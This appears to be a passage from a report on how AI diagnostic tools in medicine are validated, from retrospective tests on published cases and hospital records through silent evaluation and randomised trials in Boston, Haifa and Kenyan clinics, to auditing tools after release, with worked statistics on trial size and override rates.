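Doctors publish cases like those in the first row because they are puzzling and instructive. Microsoft's researchers acknowledged this in 2025, noting that the cases did not match the patients a deployed system would see and included no one who was healthy or had a harmless condition. As a result, they did not know whether the gains would carry over to everyday illness and could not measure how often the system would find disease in people who had none.

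That last gap matters a great deal when serious disease is rare. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have a serious disease, and the system correctly diagnoses 83% of them but also names a serious disease in 5% of the patients who have none. Among 1,000 patients, it would correctly diagnose about 17 and wrongly name a serious disease in about 49 others, so about three in four of its serious diagnoses would be false. The 5% is hypothetical, because a test in which everyone is ill can't measure the real rate.

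The physicians' score also depends on the test conditions. Twenty-one generalists tested in 2025 without search engines or other outside help correctly diagnosed 19.9% of the cases they attempted. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that the physicians in the 2026 study could consult reference material. This may explain part of their higher score. Both groups were given puzzling cases that a generalist would often refer to a specialist.

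MAI-DxO did very well on rare and difficult cases, at least when someone had investigated them thoroughly and written them up well for publication. This counts against the widespread generalisation, made by Toma and Yusupov, that medical AI is reliable only on common presentations and fails on rare ones. Memorisation is unlikely to be the main reason for these results, because in 2025 MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 most recent cases, most of which were too new for the models to have seen in training.

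The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice. On these cases, the system's lead over physicians was nearly 14 points smaller, mostly because the physicians did better. The lead might shrink further with patients whose conditions most doctors recognise, although two sets of cases are too few to establish a trend.

These patients are still a selected group. Libnanews reports that the collection contains 488 people whom the hospital admitted from its emergency department, all with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. It leaves out patients who went straight to intensive care and those whom the doctors sent home, who would include most of the patients with nothing serious.

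Clinicians reviewed 71 of the 488 records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed reference diagnoses are wrong as often, a perfect diagnostician would match only about 82% of them, barely above MAI-DxO's 80.3%. The score may therefore understate the system's accuracy, or the system may sometimes have matched a wrong diagnosis because the record suggested it. Reviewing the remaining records would help to settle this.

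When the file doesn't answer a question, the model that holds the file may make up a plausible answer. *Safe to Stop?* returns no result in this situation. Invented results let the system pursue a line of investigation that the original doctors didn't, but they may be tidier than real results, which can be late, borderline or missing because someone lost the sample.

The emergency records also seem to come from a single hospital. The collection's name marks it as an extension of MIMIC-IV, a public database whose emergency records cover about 425,000 stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV-ED*). Microsoft plans its first prospective study at the same hospital. That study will test the system on new patients in a later period, but success there would be weaker evidence of how it would perform at a rural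 hospital or one outside the United States.

### Language models across hospitals, languages and years

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes external validation as important but often neglected, and the neglect is worse for language models. Many published studies compare different models on the same questions, but very few test the same model on comparable patients in different places or years.

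Ren and colleagues found a pronounced gap between models' exam scores and their accuracy on MR-Bench, even for advanced models. But MR-Bench's hospital tasks differ from the exams in what they ask as well as in the patients and the writing, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Wu and colleagues tested models on clinical text in nine languages, but comparing a model's scores on a German coding task and an English summarising task doesn't isolate the effect of language.

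*CDPR* (2026) trains a diagnostic system on 23,377 cases from MIMIC-IV and tests it on 750 other cases from the same source, 1,500 real cases from 24 hospital departments, and 952 inpatients from a partner hospital. Three physicians rate a sample of the system's intermediate decisions, including how well the evidence supports each one. Ratings like these could show whether sound reasoning carries over to a new hospital along with accurate answers. But the three test sets differ in several ways at once, so researchers would have to match the patients before they could explain a drop in either.

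To isolate the effect of language, researchers could have clinicians translate one hospital's records and run the same fixed model on both versions. Both versions would describe the same patients, so any difference in the output, apart from random variation and translation errors, would come from the language. Comparing two hospitals instead requires first matching their patients by condition and severity.

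Accuracy is harder to compare over time because a company may replace the model behind a product while the patients are also changing. Suppose a hospital finds that its tool's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% between 2025 and 2026. To find the cause, it would need to run the old model on the new patients and the new model on the old ones, which is possible only if it kept the records and can still get the old model. It would also need to judge the older cases by the guideline of their own year. Otherwise, a model that recommends what was correct in 2025 will be marked wrong, and its trace will look unsound when it is only out of date.

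## Prospective validation in real care

A hospital that has tested a tool on its own old records still doesn't know whether doctors will open the tool, how it will handle a half-finished note, or whether patients will do better. Researchers usually approach these questions in stages, starting with studies that put nobody at risk.

### From old records to a randomised trial

| Stage | What it can show about the answer | About the trace | About the patient |
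|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on real records | How often it matches the eventual diagnosis | Whether its steps are sound, and whether the answer depends on the findings it cites | Nothing, because the care is over |
| Silent evaluation | Accuracy on new patients, with live data | The same, on notes as they stand when a decision is due | What happens without the tool |
| Small supervised use | Whether it arrives in time to be useful | Whether clinicians open it and act on it | Common harms, but not rare ones |
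| Randomised trial | Whether access to it changes decisions | Its effect, if the trial randomises the trace | Whether access changes outcomes |

To test the anaemia tool retrospectively, researchers would take last year's records of tired patients, cut each record off at the point where the doctor had to decide, and run the tool on what remains. They could repeat this as often as they like, for example with and without the nurse's note "query bowel cancer". But the records contain only the tests that earlier doctors chose to order.

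In a silent evaluation, the hospital runs the tool on current patients and stores the output where the treating doctors can't see it. Because the patients are new, their cases can't have been in the model's training data. The data are also less tidy, since a ferritin result may be pending or a doctor's note unfinished. Because nobody acts on the output, the hospital can also see how patients fare without the tool. That becomes harder once doctors use it, since a patient whom the tool correctly flags may get treatment and never develop the problem. The hospital has to decide in advance what to do if the tool flags a danger that the doctors have missed. One option is for a clinician outside the treating team to read the urgent outputs each day. A silent evaluation can't measure how much doctors rely on the tool, because they don't see its output.

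Next, a few clinicians use the tool on real patients under close supervision. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that an international group published in 2022, sets out what researchers should report from such studies, including how far clinicians used the tool as intended, how often they agreed with it, what errors occurred, how usable it was, and what the developers changed during the study. The guideline covers only reporting, so following it doesn't make a tool safe or a study well designed.

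Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe several problems that a test of accuracy would have missed. The problems arose during early use of AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during the visit, at Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another version, acknowledging an urgent alert set off a new check, which could produce another alert, and so on. Alerts about missing details of the patient's history also appeared too often, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

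Penda's staff also audited 100 random cases from the first version. They gave 64 outputs the top score of five, 21 a four and 14 a neutral three. One case had too few notes to judge. None of the outputs was unsafe. Yet clinicians used that version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to get the tool or not, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. The trial measures the combined effect of everything that comes with the tool, including the answer, any trace, the screen layout and the staff training. To learn what the trace contributes, researchers have to randomise the trace separately.

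### Real emergency records in Boston

A team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a widely reported retrospective test in *Science* on 30 April 2026. The study's management cases drew the complaint about marking schemes that reward long lists, but its emergency department experiment used real records and a different kind of marking. The team tested o1, a December 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced.

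In the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each listed differential diagnoses for the same randomly selected patients on arrival, at the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who wrote them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, they answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time. The team did not clean up the records first, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

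The preprint covers 79 patients. The table shows how many of them had the exact diagnosis, or one very close to it, on each list:

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 52 (65.8%) | 43 (54.4%) | 38 (48.1%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (69.6%) | 48 (60.8%) | 40 (50.6%) |
| Admission | 63 (79.7%) | 60 (75.9%) | 54 (68.4%) |

The published version has 76 patients and similar results. At arrival, o1 was right for 67.1% of them (51 patients), and the two physicians were right for 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38), according to epocrates, a clinical reference service.

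The model's lead is largest when there is least information, which is when a second opinion might help most. But two physicians are a small sample, and at the second point in the preprint they differed from each other by eight patients, slightly more than the gap between the model and the better physician. All 79 patients have a result at admission, so the sample seems to leave out everyone the hospital sent home. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that the study doesn't analyse which kinds of patients the model got wrong, such as older people or those who don't speak English.

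The graders in this experiment assessed only diagnoses. A separate experiment in the preprint assessed written reasoning on 20 teaching cases, each presented in four stages. On R-IDEA, the scale for trainees' notes, o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 responses, attending physicians on 28 and trainees on 16. However, the model's first lists of diagnoses did not include significantly more of those that a doctor must not miss. That comparison covered only 18 cases, so it could easily have failed to detect a real difference. The lack of clear evidence that the model's first lists were safer, despite its nearly perfect score for written reasoning, is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of safety.

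Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials mainly because they tested the model on its own, and a doctor might ignore its good suggestions or follow its bad ones. They also point out that emergency decisions often have more to do with how urgent a case is, whether to admit the patient and what to do immediately than with the exact diagnosis. Peter Brodeur adds in the Scientific Frontline article that a model could name the right diagnosis and also recommend unnecessary tests that harm the patient, which a score for diagnoses wouldn't show. In DHI's *AI vs. physicians* (2026), he says the next step is to see whether physicians make better decisions with these models than with conventional resources.

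### SHAKED in an emergency department

SHAKED, a system built on several large language models, is in small-scale, supervised use. Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, developed it for its own emergency departments. It suggests diagnoses and treatments, helps prioritise scans, warns of patients who may deteriorate and answers questions about a patient's file, according to AFORAM's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026). That description does not mention the system displaying its reasoning.

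*Nature Medicine* published an evaluation of SHAKED in August 2026. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises it as a first-stage DECIDE-AI study of 1,138 patients over four weeks. Doctors in one emergency unit could use the tool, while those in a parallel unit worked as usual. Syfrah (2025) reproduces what appears to be the study's registration, which describes an observational study, so differences between the units' patients or staff could affect the comparison.

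Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. These results are encouraging but don't rule out uncommon harm. With one inappropriate output in 100, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. When researchers see no events among n patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. If half of the 1,138 patients were in the unit with the tool, that is 3/569, or about one patient in 190. The relevant number of patients is smaller than 569, because the doctors often didn't open the tool.

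Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift also cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 36% after four hours and 13% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue during shifts. Fatigue may explain why doctors open the tool less at the end of a shift, but they start each shift fresh, so it doesn't explain why use fell over four weeks unless the shifts got longer. Hours on shift also correlate with the time of day and how crowded the department is, so even the decline within a shift may not be due to fatigue. The novelty may have worn off over the four weeks, or the doctors may have decided that the tool seldom told them anything they didn't know. They were more likely to use it when consulting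 radiology (odds ratio 2.98), so they hadn't abandoned it altogether.

Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the tool, but this difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.077). A month before the study was published, Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026) reported that, according to the developers, SHAKED had shortened admission by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. These much larger reductions cover six months and include the children's department, so they don't strictly contradict the study. But the article gives no comparison group, and waiting times can change for many reasons in six months. The study is therefore more credible, even though it wasn't randomised.

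### Sixteen clinics in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial ran from April to July 2025 in 16 Penda clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who learns from the alerts would also use that knowledge with later patients.

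The tool used GPT-4o, a model without special reasoning training. It read the notes as the clinician typed and showed green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones, along with suggestions on diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians had to open and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they could ignore its advice.

Korom and colleagues describe a prompt that asks the model for a colour, a rationale for that colour and a suggested action. The tool therefore generates a short justification rather than an extended chain of thought. If the model writes the three parts in that order, the rationale can't have influenced the colour, although it could have influenced the suggested action. Penda chose speed over reasoning ability because advice that arrives after the decision is of little use. Delay will also be a problem for any clinic that wants long traces during an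 11-minute consultation.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians reviewed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

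| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial didn't show a benefit. The adjusted ratio favours the tool even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585.

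An uneven mix of patients between clinics can reverse a result. Suppose 1% of patients fail treatment in one clinic and 3% in another, and a tool lowers both rates by a quarter. If 70% of the patients seen with the tool attend the worse clinic, against 30% of those seen without it, the raw failure rates are 1.8% with the tool and 1.6% without. The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend on a statistical model. Randomising clinicians separately within each clinic would have kept the groups more alike.

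The clearest benefit was in the notes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that expert physicians reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing whether a clinician had used the tool. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the recorded diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. These ratings are good evidence of better documentation but weaker evidence of better thinking, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, and the notes might therefore have improved more than the care.

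The trial also provides some rare data on how clinicians respond to advice in practice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts:

| Quality of the advice | Alerts | Clinician's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed in part | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Not followed | 232 |

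The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to good advice. Clinicians presumably followed most of this advice only partly or not at all. The main problem seems to have been too little reliance on the tool, whereas doctors in the vignette experiments followed most of the right advice and a worrying share of the wrong advice. The situations differ, however, because a red alert appears when the model disagrees with what the clinician has already written. Following it means changing course in the middle of a visit.

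The 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts are too few to measure over-reliance precisely. If clinicians had followed 30% of them, the 95% interval would run from roughly 16% to 44%.

The experts attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Penda regularly audits its clinicians, and clinicians can pass on what they learn from the tool to colleagues in the same clinic, so the trial may understate the tool's effect elsewhere. The trial may also be a poor guide to newer models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time.

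### Why outcomes are hard to move

Most patients in primary care recover regardless of what the clinician does, and some get worse despite good care. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients fail treatment, and better decisions could have prevented eight of those failures. If a tool flags six of the eight and clinicians act on 60% of the flags, it prevents about 3.6 failures. That is almost half of the preventable failures, but the overall failure rate falls only from 2.0% to 1.64%.

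In their earlier study of 39,849 visits at Penda, Korom and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or about 72 per 1,000. The Penda trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If both estimates are right, only about one in 14 of the prevented errors would have led to a failure within two weeks. Some of the others might have caused harm later, and some were probably harmless.

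Small differences require very large trials. To compare two proportions p₁ and p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real) at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, this gives about 10,800.

This assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Here, the intraclass correlation ρ is the share of variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. With m patients per clinician, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients. The Kenyan trial had about 94 patients per clinician. If ρ is 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93, and the number needed rises to about 20,800 per arm.

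| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per arm if independent | Patients per arm in clusters of 94 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,800 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,100 | 141,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure (first row), and they enrolled enough patients to do so. That was an ambitious target for a tool that clinicians may ignore. To detect the effect in the second row, they would have needed about 220 clinicians per arm instead of about 50. Deaths and hospital admissions are even rarer than treatment failure, so a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in them.

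The interval for the effect runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but can't distinguish a small benefit from none, so it doesn't show that the tool is ineffective.

### A trial of the trace itself

The Kenyan trial and the SHAKED evaluation compared clinicians who had a tool with clinicians who didn't. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that made the same comparison. A chatbot interviewed patients before their appointments and wrote a report for the specialist. The trial had 2,069 participants and 111 specialists in two Chinese hospitals, and consultations were 28.7% shorter with the chatbot. None of the three studies varied the reasoning that clinicians saw, so none shows whether a trace helps.

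Tao and colleagues looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot. A classifier could not tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's report from those of doctors who didn't, which the researchers take as strong evidence against direct copying. But this is only weak evidence about whether doctors relied on the report, because if a doctor follows one wrong suggestion in fifty, her notes as a whole will look much the same as before.

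The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, they could read about 60 words in that time. The traces in the radiologists' experiment averaged 189 words, so a busy specialist might read only a third of one.

Spitzer and colleagues did randomise the trace, but in a picture quiz, and GPT-4 sometimes gave different answers in different formats. A trial in real care could avoid both limitations:

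1. A fixed version of the model writes an answer and a trace for every patient. Only then does a computer decide at random whether the doctor sees the answer alone or both. The answers in the two groups therefore come from the same process.
2. The software records what the doctor had planned, if she has written it down, whether she opened the trace, and what she finally decided.
3. A panel judges whether each recommendation was right, using the full record and later results. The panel doesn't see the trace, the group or the doctor's decision.
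4. Other clinicians grade the soundness of the traces, including those that no doctor saw. They don't know the group, the decision or what happened to the patient, because a bad outcome can make reasonable steps look careless.
5. The researchers report how often doctors followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice, separately for each group.

The grades in step 4 would help show whether traces persuade doctors or warn them. The researchers could measure the trace's effect separately for wrong advice whose trace contains a recognisable mistake and for wrong advice whose steps all look plausible. A trial that reported only the average could find no effect because warnings in the first group cancelled out persuasion in the second. The researchers could also measure how often a faulty step in the trace makes doctors reject correct advice.

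All patients assigned to the trace group should stay in it for the main analysis, even if their doctor never opened the trace. Doctors probably open traces more often when a case is difficult, so comparing cases with opened and unopened traces would mix the effect of the trace with the difficulty of the case.

Randomising by patient needs fewer participants than randomising by doctor, and the software can easily hide or show a trace. But each doctor then sees answers both with and without traces, and one who finds several mistakes in the traces may start to distrust the other answers too. Each clinic could limit this by switching between the two displays every few weeks, but the trial would have to be larger.

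The number of wrong recommendations would largely determine the trial's size. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in how often doctors follow wrong advice requires about 350 wrong recommendations per group. If the tool is wrong for 10% of patients, the trial would need 3,500 patients per group, or 7,000 in all. This is fewer than the Kenyan trial enrolled, and far fewer than it would need to detect a small change in outcomes. If the tool is wrong for only 4% of patients, the trial would need about 8,800 per group.

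The researchers couldn't shorten the trial by planting errors, as Qazi and colleagues did with written cases, because that could harm real patients. They would have to wait for the tool to make its own mistakes, with an independent clinician checking urgent recommendations as they appeared. The trial would show whether doctors decide better with the trace than with the answer alone, but not that the trace improves patients' health.

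### After release

A trial's result applies to the version that the researchers tested. The trial in Kenya used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o with a particular prompt and settings. AI Consult is designed to work with any model. Korom and colleagues present this as an advantage because Penda can easily switch to a better or cheaper model, but each switch produces a tool that nobody has yet tested in practice.

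A hospital should ask its supplier to keep the tool's version fixed and to announce changes in advance. The fixed version has to include the prompt, the settings and any documents the tool searches. If doctors see a summary of the model's reasoning, it also has to include the model that writes the summary, because the supplier could otherwise change what doctors read without changing the tool's answers.

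Before accepting an update, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same private set of its own cases. It should compare individual cases as well as the totals. Suppose the old version gets 360 of 400 cases right and the new one gets 364. The new version might have corrected 22 old mistakes and made 18 new ones, and doctors who have learned where the old version tends to fail won't expect the new mistakes. Some answers will change by chance, so the hospital should also run the old version twice to see how many do. After that, it can run the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks. Clinicians should also grade a sample of the new traces, since the reasoning can get worse while the answers stay the same.

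Regular audits can find problems that develop between updates. The hospital needs to store the record as the model received it, the model's answer, the exact text that the doctor saw, the model version and the doctor's decision. An auditor needs the original input to rerun the model without a stray remark and check whether the trace is faithful. The sample also has to be large enough to catch rare mistakes. If 1% of traces contain a dangerous mistake, an audit of 100 traces will miss the problem 37% of the time, and an audit of 300 will miss it about 5% of the time. Most of the sample should be random so that the hospital can estimate the overall rate of mistakes, but the hospital can add cases that involve rare conditions or advice that the doctor rejected.

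A language model could screen more traces than clinicians have time to read, but clinicians would have to check its judgements. In the earlier Penda study, clinicians who had AI Consult made 13% fewer treatment errors according to physician reviewers and 22% fewer according to GPT-4.1. A hospital that relied on GPT-4.1's judgements alone would have estimated a considerably larger benefit.

Hospitals can't count on doctors to report problems. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital tried with 28 physicians and then offered hospital-wide. Over five months, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, but they gave less feedback than the physicians in the pilot. Yuksel concludes that the hospital needs automated monitoring too.

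The override rate, or how often doctors reject the tool's advice, is easy to collect automatically but hard to interpret. With p, a and b as in the formula for team accuracy,

Override rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time, and doctors follow 90% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. They override 22% of its recommendations (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7). A year later, the tool is right only 70% of the time. Doctors still follow 90% of right advice, but they have become less careful and now follow 50% of wrong advice. The override rate is still 22% (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5), but the share of patients whose doctor follows wrong advice has risen from 6% to 15%.

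A change in the override rate is also ambiguous, since fewer overrides could mean that the tool has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it. Alert rates are ambiguous too. In the earlier Penda study, the share of visits in which the tool's first output was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians learned to avoid mistakes, but the clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. And if doctors stop opening a tool, as many did with SHAKED, the override rate describes only the patients for whom they still use it. To interpret any of these figures, the hospital needs clinicians to check a random sample of recommendations for errors, including ones that doctors accepted.
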